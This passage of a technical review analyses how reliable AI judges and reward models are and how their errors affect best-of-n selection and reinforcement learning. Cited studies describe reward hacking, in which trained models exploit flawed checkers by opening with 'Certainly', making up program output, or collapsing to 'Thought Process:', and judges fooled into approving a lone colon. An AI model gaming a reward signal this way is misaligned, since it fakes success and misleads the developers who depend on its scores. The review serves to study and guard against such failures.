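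Errors can also raise the coefficient. If a judge credits one answer with several points it doesn't make, those points will seem more closely related than they are. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. They clustered in certain questions and answers, which brought KR-20 back up to 0.52, so the close match with the correct verdicts is partly a coincidence.

Zhu raises a related objection to Choi and colleagues' conclusion that a model isn't capable of judging if its marginal reliability is under 0.7. The same judge could pass that threshold on answers that differ more in quality.

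Zhu's other two warnings are about figures that look like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index Φ(λ) is the average squared distance between the answers' universe scores and the pass mark λ, divided by the same average for their observed scores. This ratio is not a probability, and it tends to be higher when answers lie far from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often the decision would match one based on the whole list. The table compares the figures for a pass mark of five points.

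| Figure | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (no pass mark) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index, Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The first three figures are nearly the same for the judge as for a perfect one, and two of them are higher for the judge. Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts too, at least for a labeled subset. Zhu also recommends reporting how much the answers differ, because even a G study's coefficients depend on it.

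Nearly all of Haiku's errors were in the answer's favor. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points they made. None of these coefficients measures the direction of a judge's errors.

### Counting errors in each direction

With ground truth, a developer can measure the two kinds of error separately. A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The false acceptance rate is 1 minus the specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labeled.

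*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the full breakdown for an AI judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Two of the paper's authors checked the answers against official ones and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% (TP) | 0.9% (FP) |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% (FN) | 27.1% (TN) |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers (both accepted 61.2% and both rejected 27.1%). Its sensitivity was 61.2/72.0, or 85%, and its false acceptance rate was 0.9/28.0, or about 3%. Most of its errors were false rejections, often of correct answers that it judged not specific enough.

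The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes the table in one number, from −1 for a judge that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right:

MCC = (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

This is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, the judge's verdict and the truth. For the legal judge it is (0.612×0.271 − 0.009×0.108)/√(0.621×0.720×0.379×0.280), or 0.165/0.218 = 0.76.

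A lenient judge could make the same number of mistakes on the same answers with the two kinds swapped, wrongly accepting 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly rejecting 0.9%.

| Measure | Legal judge | Lenient judge (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 99% |
| False acceptance rate | 3% | 39% |

The two judges have identical percent agreement, and their kappa and MCC differ only slightly. But a model trained against the lenient judge would be rewarded for 39% of its wrong answers. A model trained against the legal judge would lose the reward for 15% of its correct answers but would find few wrong answers that earn it.

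A single agreement coefficient can hide whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare a Gemini judge with people who had graded the same proofs. The researchers had to read the cases where the two disagreed to find that the judge was too strict. It had rejected proofs for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when they used it correctly.

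Kappa and the MCC also change with the share of correct answers. If a model improves until 95% of its answers are correct, while the legal judge keeps the same sensitivity and false acceptance rate, the MCC falls from 0.76 to 0.45. Kenton and colleagues look for judge hacking in a falling correlation between verdicts and correctness. Because that correlation can also fall when the model improves, it helps to check whether the judge's two error rates have changed.

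### Discrimination and bias

A judge can have a high false acceptance rate because it can't tell right from wrong answers, or because it accepts answers too easily. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge a certain amount of evidence of correctness, that correct answers give more on average, and that the judge accepts any answer above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the standard formulas:

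d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

Here H is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and FA is the share of wrong ones it accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for correct answers and the average for wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint of those two averages, and is positive if the judge is reluctant to accept. The formulas assume the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of answer.

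For the legal judge, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.032) is −1.85, so d′ is 2.9 and c is 0.41. The invented lenient judge has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of −0.98. The two judges are almost equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and differ mainly in how much evidence they require to accept an answer. A developer could fix much of the lenient judge's problem by raising that threshold. If d′ were low, moving the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

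*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that how an answer is presented can move the threshold. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke one, the evidence always included the customer review that revealed it. The researchers varied only the recommending model's account of the checks it had supposedly made and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described.

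The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But in the most affected overseer, more elaborate accounts raised the share of good recommendations it rejected from 58% to 96%. Labeling the reviews reduced this effect without removing it. The two Claude models hardly changed. Because the evidence of each error was plainly visible, the study didn't test whether a detailed account could distract an overseer from a subtler mistake.

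Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models tell true from false in 168,000 trials and found that temperature changed discrimination and the criterion together. Judges tested at different temperatures may therefore differ in more than the random variation between repeated runs.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic's objections help only if the judge uses them well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training models or selecting outputs against the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

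Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of its cases that the judge identifies and the share of those identifications that are right. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The table also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves instead of relying on what the debaters wrote.

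| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
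| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more harmful in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas false rejections only withhold a reward.

Debate helped when two conditions held. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. Second, the judge had to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing often just summarized the objections.

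In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's opinion would produce the same match, so the high rates of checking are important evidence that the judge did more than copy.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. On the main code pairing, debate still did better than two consultants, so extra compute alone does not explain the gain there.

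We can't tell which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and in each one both conditions held or both failed. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Still, before training, developers could read the judge's explanations to see whether it checks the critic's claims. Unlike comparing the critic with the judge, this doesn't require an answer key. Testing whether the judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs wouldn't reveal a failure to check claims, because a judge that always believed the critic could be perfectly consistent.

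### How people and models revise their verdicts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, compares judges' answers before and after a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study recruited 507 people across its human experiments, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (guessing would give 50%). Hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

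The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B model dropped from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human ones because the commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had less room to improve and further to fall.

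For a closer comparison, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to around 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while the other three commercial models did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate with the true belief (from 91% to 93%) and less accurate with the false one (from 13% to 8%). However, a belief written into a prompt is a poor substitute for a human conviction, because a model that sticks to it may only be following instructions.

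Combining people's independent votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after. The same method brought no significant gain for AI judges, and forcing them to agree made them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after reading a debate, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 49% for a majority vote taken before they conferred. In panels where most members held the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Every panel that reached consensus would still have scored 100% on percent agreement.

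## How selecting high scores turns judge error into lost accuracy

Best-of-n selection favors answers the judge overrates as well as answers that are good. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the judge's reliability and on the shape of its error distribution, which reliability does not measure.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a judge's score S is an answer's true value R plus an error, and that both are normal and independent of each other. If σ_R and σ_E are their standard deviations, the reliability is

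ρ = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_E²)

Now take all the answers with a score of s. Their average true value lies on a regression line whose slope is the covariance of R and S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of R, the covariance is just σ_R², so the slope equals the reliability. With μ as the average true value and an average error of zero,

E[R | S = s] = μ + ρ(s − μ)

If the reliability is 0.6, answers that score 10 points above average are only 6 points better than average. Pupils with the top mark in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next for the same reason.

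In best-of-n, the winner has the highest of n scores. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is then m_n standard deviations above average, and one standard deviation of the scores is σ_R/√ρ. Multiplying by the slope gives the gain in true value:

gain in score = σ_R × m_n / √ρ

gain in true value = σ_R × √ρ × m_n

For 16 candidates, m_n is 1.77, which gives these gains in units of σ_R:

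| Reliability | Gain in score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 2.28 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

The least reliable judge reports the largest improvement and delivers the smallest. A developer who sees only the scores could easily prefer it.

Extra candidates can make up for low reliability, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues note that m_n grows like √(2 log n). It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A judge with a reliability of 0.6 needs 40 candidates to match a judge with a reliability of 0.9 choosing from 16. Low reliability shrinks the true gain, but at any reliability above zero the gain is still positive and grows with n. Gao and colleagues derive the same result. Because true reward fell in their experiments, they conclude that something other than this kind of noise must have caused the drop.

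In these formulas, reliability is the share of score variance among answers to the same question that reflects correctness. A generalizability coefficient can be much higher because its numerator also includes shared error. In the invented example of four judges called twice each, the coefficient was 0.40/0.511, or 0.78, where 0.40 is the debate variance. If correctness accounts for 0.30 of that 0.40, the slope is 0.30/0.511, or 0.59. If it accounts for only 0.10, the slope is 0.20. A coefficient for a fixed judge overstates the slope even more.

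### Picking the best of ten submissions

Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a developer can submit several versions of a model and report only the best result. If the versions are equally good, the expected inflation is m_n times the standard deviation of the benchmark's measurement error. Messing simulated this with the variance components from the ratings of political ideology. With one judge, one prompt wording and ten submissions, the best score was on average 0.26 points too high on a five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings reduced the inflation by 12%, using three judges by 30%, and combining three judges with five wordings by 46%.

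Judges' general severity contributes 73% of the variance behind the 0.26-point inflation. The calculation draws severity separately for each submission, as if a different judge scored each one. If one judge scored all ten, its severity would shift every score equally and add nothing to the inflation from picking the highest. The remaining 27% of the variance would inflate the selected score by about 0.14 points. The simulation also covers only the score, so it does not show any loss of true quality.

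### Only the top of the ranking counts

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity, which it credits to earlier work, to determine when selection reduces true quality. If we rank all the answers a model might give to a question by the judge's score, u is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and Q(u) is the average true value of the answers at that position.

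An answer at position u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's position has density n × u^(n−1). The expected true value of the winner is therefore

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Best-of-n selects the candidate with the highest judge score, so only the order of the scores matters. On average, the winner is at quantile n/(n + 1) of the score distribution, which means the result depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers by score 47% of the time.

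A judge that ranks most answers well can therefore still select bad ones if it misjudges a small share of answers at the top. Suppose that in one judge's ranking, an answer's chance of being correct rises steadily from 20% at the bottom to 80% at the top. A second judge ranks answers just as well, except that some trick fools it into giving wrong answers very high scores, so only 10% of the answers in its top 2% are correct.

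| Candidates | Winner correct, first judge | Winner correct, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 6 | 71% | 64% |
| 16 | 76% | 57% |
| 64 | 79% | 29% |
| 256 | 80% | 10% |

The second judge is best with six candidates. A test that averages over all answers would barely distinguish the two judges, because they differ on only one answer in fifty.

Gui and colleagues also give the effect of adding one more candidate:

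V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u)

Adding a candidate to the existing n changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. For any position u, the current best lies below u with probability u^n, and the new candidate lies above u with probability 1 − u. When the new candidate replaces the current best, the result changes by the difference in Q between their positions. If Q never falls as u rises, an extra candidate never hurts on average. If Q rises up to some u and falls from there on, V(n) has a single peak, and a developer can stop at the first n where another candidate fails to help.

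However, finding that peak requires enough candidates. A flaw confined to a fraction δ of the answers can change V(n) by at most nδ times the range of true values. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has almost no effect with ten candidates, but it can largely determine V(n) with several thousand. A curve that is still rising at n = 16 is weak evidence of how it behaves at n = 1,000.

### Rare, very large errors

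Whether Q starts to fall depends on what produces the judge's highest scores. Suppose half the answers are correct, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. A score of 4 requires an error of 3 if the answer is correct and an error of 4 if it is wrong. The score is good evidence of correctness only if errors of 4 are much rarer than errors of 3.

With normal errors of standard deviation 1, errors of 4 are 33 times rarer than errors of 3, and the ratio keeps growing at higher scores. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per point, the ratio stays at 2.7 however high the score. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. With three degrees of freedom, errors of 4 are 2.5 times rarer than errors of 3, but errors of 100 are almost as common as errors of 99. The table shows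 the chance that an answer is correct, given its score, when all three distributions have a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true values and errors that are independent of them. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the best possible answer if the errors are normal, but levels off if they are Laplace and eventually falls back to the level of a random choice if they are heavy-tailed. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the best n is 11. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives even heavier tails, and between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom.

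A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to cause the decline. If a judge's errors are normally distributed except for a small share from a heavy-tailed distribution, that share produces nearly all the most extreme scores. Reducing the share delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. AI judges do make isolated large errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites judges that could be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

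Most AI judges score on a short scale, so their errors are bounded and many answers tie for the top score. With enough candidates, best-of-n picks at random among the answers with the top score, and its accuracy on the question approaches the share of those answers that are correct. Accuracy can still fall as candidates are added if answers with the top score are correct less often than those just below it.

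### Errors that are larger for bad answers

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if they are larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Suppose a judge gives correct answers an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This judge ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time. If half the answers are correct, an answer that scores 1.5 has a 79% probability of being correct. At a score of 2 the probability is 67%, and at 3 it is only 6%, because a score of 3 is four standard deviations above the average for correct answers but three above the average for wrong ones.

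Gui and colleagues show that, at high enough scores, a difference in the variance of the judge's scores always outweighs a difference in their averages. This is because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, divided by the variance. As n grows, best-of-n therefore converges on answers from whichever quality level has the most variable scores, even if that level is the worst.

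This pattern is plausible for AI judges. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to arguments that would fool an expert. But errors could be larger for good answers, for instance if a judge sometimes fails to recognise an unusual but brilliant solution. By the same reasoning, best-of-n would then converge on the best answers.

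### Synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated scores. In the main set, true values were uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the best answer was 1.73 above average. They combined nine kinds of error with six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination.

With normal errors, the winning candidate's true value rose up to n = 512 candidates at every correlation. With Laplace errors, it showed no statistically supported decline. With heavy-tailed errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it declined at every correlation. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed in theory, but the decline lay beyond 512 candidates.

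A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. For the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and 512 candidates from 0.50 to 0.30. Reliability in this model is the square of the correlation, so selecting with a heavy-tailed judge still did harm beyond 32 candidates at a reliability of 0.90, while selecting with a judge that had normal errors did no harm even at a reliability of 0.25.

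Other simulations used normally distributed errors whose size depended on answer quality. When errors were larger for good answers, the quality of the answer selected by best-of-n rose up to n = 512 in all six cases. When errors were larger for bad answers, quality peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 in four of the six cases and then declined. In the worst case, it fell 1.94 from its peak. No answer is more than 1.73 above average, so selecting from 512 candidates did worse than picking at random. The judge in one of the four declining cases had a rank accuracy of 82.8%, the share of pairs in which it scored the better answer higher. With this judge, quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60.

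The variation in error size was extreme, with a standard deviation 7.4 times as large for the worst answers as for the best. The limits on true value also mattered. When Gui and colleagues replaced the uniform true values with normally distributed ones, which have no upper limit, declines occurred in 17 of the 54 combinations instead of 24, because a very high score could now indicate an even better answer. The simulations show that a judge with good average accuracy can fail, but they don't measure how often real judges do. Such failures were rare in the same paper's tests on real answers.

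### Curves fitted to reward models

Before this theory, researchers described the rise and fall of true reward with fitted curves. Gao and colleagues optimized models from the GPT-3 family against small reward models and used a larger reward model as the truth. In their formulas, d is the square root of the drift from the original model, measured as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

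best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formulas peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

In the normal model with independent errors, the true gain is roughly σ_R × √(2ρ) × d for large n, so reliability determines α, and β is zero. Gao and colleagues also connect α with ordinary noise, and they attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might overrate extremely long answers because longer answers were better at every length in its training data. A reliability study on ordinary answers could therefore help to predict α but not β, which determines whether the true gain peaks.

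The peak's location is also very sensitive to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.20, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. If β is 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates. In reinforcement learning, where d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the same change divides the number of steps before the peak by about 2.7. Even with a good estimate of β, a forecast of when the decline begins could be wrong by a large factor.

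Larger reward models had a smaller β. The size of the model being optimized made little difference to where the peak fell, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how the height of the peak depends on the data used to train the reward model. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required multiplying the data. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under their theory, the permitted divergence should increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This doesn't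 apply directly to a prompted AI judge, which has no comparable training set to count.

### Why repeat noise slows training and stable error steers it

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

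*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise in the judge's scores can flip the sign of an advantage. Suppose an answer is one standard deviation better than its group's average and the noise is normal. If the reliability within the group is 0.5, the answer gets the correct sign about 84% of the time. At a reliability of 0.2, this falls to about 69%. The mistaken updates point in different directions, so the correct ones outweigh them over many steps. But if the judge always gives numbered lists an extra half point, every update that involves a list pushes in the same direction.

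For yes-or-no verdicts, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes random errors in one number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Random errors reduce the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. The model learns more slowly as J approaches zero, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below it. The judge of legal answers described earlier has a J of 0.82, and the invented lenient judge has a J of 0.60. If their errors were random, a model would learn roughly three quarters as fast from the lenient judge as from the original one. If the lenient judge instead wrongly accepted answers because of something the model could learn to produce, J would not predict the outcome.

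Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference by planting errors in a program that checked sums with decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning and left the final accuracy about the same. Wrongly rejecting answers with a certain piece of mathematical formatting had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that formatting. Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

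In two other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped rising too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that run, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start of training and how much extra reward the word earned. The model did not exploit a planted error that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

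The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would follow, and a checker with a very low false acceptance rate at the start could still cause a collapse. These errors were planted in a program, but AI judges have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that scored phrases that introduce reasoning too highly. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

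### When noise does not cancel out

Random errors can also lower final accuracy. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, a model that learns more slowly ends up less accurate. Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from its original version. With this penalty, a weaker signal from the judge makes the model settle at a lower accuracy, which longer training may not improve. In a study with both a fixed training length and such a penalty, Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by only about four points, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

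Noise can also bias training if the developer converts scores to pass or fail. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7 and two answers both deserve 0.6, but the second is vaguer. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, so the first passes 16% of the time and the second 37%. Training on the raw scores would reward both equally on average, but training on passes rewards vagueness. Averaging eight calls before applying the pass mark reduces the pass rates to 0.2% and 17%, so the vaguer answer still has an advantage. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by using the share of favorable votes as the reward, with no pass mark.

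Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem when all the answers in a group are equally good. Their scores then differ only because of noise, and the division enlarges these differences until they count as much as real ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, only the sign of the difference matters. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 therefore have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.1.

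Averaging votes does not prevent this. Suppose one answer in a group of eight gets one favorable vote out of eight and the others get none. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had received all eight votes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a recommendation system trained on the averaged choices of up to 40 people, where one person's choice could count as much as a unanimous one. One run diverged after about 850 steps, though another setup with a control on length trained normally.

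The division enlarges stable errors too. If a judge gives the longer of two equally good answers an extra 0.01 points and its scores don't vary between repeats, the longer answer always gets the full positive advantage. As a model improves and more of its groups contain only good answers, such small preferences could make up a growing share of the training signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that updates become noisier as the variance of the rewards within a group shrinks. In experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

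## Which measurements predict failure on single answers

The theory of selection suggests measuring two things before optimizing against a judge: how good its top-scoring answers really are, and how well its scores separate answers to the same question. Researchers have tried both measurements on real answers, along with several simpler checks. Many of their experiments used reward models instead of prompted AI judges.

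### The quality of the top-scoring answers

The tail statistic that Gui and colleagues propose compares the top of a judge's ranking with the whole of it. If Q(u) is again the average true value of answers at position u, and the top group begins at position τ, then

tail statistic = average of Q(u) for u above τ − average of Q(u) for all u

When a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a value of −0.10 means the answers the judge rates highest are correct 10 percentage points less often than answers picked at random. Calculating this value requires knowing which answers are correct.

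The tail statistic depends on how much of the ranking counts as the top. In the last section's invented example of a judge fooled by a trick, it is −0.39 for the top 2% but about +0.17 for the top 12.5%. The positive value is misleading, because with 32 candidates this judge would pick a correct answer only 45% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A narrow top group catches such flaws but requires many labeled answers.

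For mathematics, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write 256 answers to each problem in a competition set and a school set, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline up to n = 256 on either set. The only clear failure was on the competition problems, when a reward model called Tulu saw only the answers. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. The tail statistic for the top 1% of answers fell from +0.054 to −0.031.

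Leaving out the question also changed the chat format in which Tulu received the answer, so the missing question was not the whole cause. When Gui and colleagues kept the format and masked the question, the peak moved to n = 96, and the drop after it was small enough to be due to chance. Shuffling the questions cut Tulu's rank accuracy from 74% to 61%, but again there was no clear drop at higher n.

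They also used public data with 32 answers per question on five tasks, scored by thirteen reward models. The tail statistic for the top four answers was negative in only six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two answers (n = 2) and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other reward models made results worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so its size did not prevent the loss. The risk also depended on which model had written the programs, and the cause of the reward models' errors is still unclear.

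To test the statistic as a warning, Gui and colleagues split the questions in half. They used one half to calculate the statistic and choose a maximum n, and the other to check whether this cap improved accuracy. The cap clearly helped in nine of 130 tests. When one of these nine was paired with one of the other 121, the tail statistic gave the higher risk to the test where the cap clearly helped 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy, which averages over all pairs of answers, did so 97.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spread of the top scores, which can be calculated without correct answers, did so 35.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

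The tail statistic can show which values of n are risky, unlike rank accuracy, because best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores. In the six combinations with a negative statistic, the cap gained 9.2 points over always choosing from 32 answers. But this was a fairly easy forecast, because the two halves contained different questions but had the same tasks, reward model and models writing the answers. A developer with correct answers for half the questions could also just plot accuracy against n.

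### Separating answers to the same question

The normal model in the last section predicts that a judge achieves a fraction √ρ of the gain from perfect selection, where √ρ is the within-question correlation between scores and true values. Landesberg calculates this correlation after removing each question's average.

Landesberg's comparison of five judges, on up to 500 questions with four answers each, makes it possible to check this prediction.

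| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-question correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-question correlation is within six points of the actual share for every judge, while the overall correlation is 11 to 23 points too high. However, the overall correlation ranks the five judges correctly, while the within-question correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. Either correlation would have identified the best of these judges, but the within-question correlation predicts much more accurately how much selection will gain.

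The overall correlation is also easy to inflate. In the main study of 5,000 questions, where GPT-5 was the judge, adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. In comparisons where GPT-5 picked one answer over the other, it ranked the unhelpful answer correctly 98.2% of the time, but it was no better at choosing among the good answers, which it ranked correctly 67.6% of the time.

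The prediction also held on a set of 512 mathematics problems with known answers, where the within-question correlation was 0.30 and selection achieved 30% of the possible gain. It failed in a small pilot in which one model wrote all four answers to each question, as in ordinary best-of-n. The within-question correlation was 0.29, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 questions, so the low gain could be due to chance.

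Ties explain part of GPT-5's poor performance. It could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same question got the same score 66.5% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% when there were two candidates. When it chose among four candidates by comparing every pair, it did worse than when it scored each one separately (69% compared with 80%, on 40 questions). GPT-4.1 mini also did worse.

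Scoring each answer five times and averaging also broke many of the ties, but raised accuracy by only three percentage points. The spread of the five scores correlated at 0.26 with how much a question would have gained from using the reference scores instead of the judge's, while the gap between the judge's top two scores had almost no correlation with that gain. The spread can therefore give some warning of bad choices without an answer key. Unexpectedly, questions with a wider spread had slightly fewer wrong choices. The correlation arose because those choices were much worse.

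### Noise in preference labels

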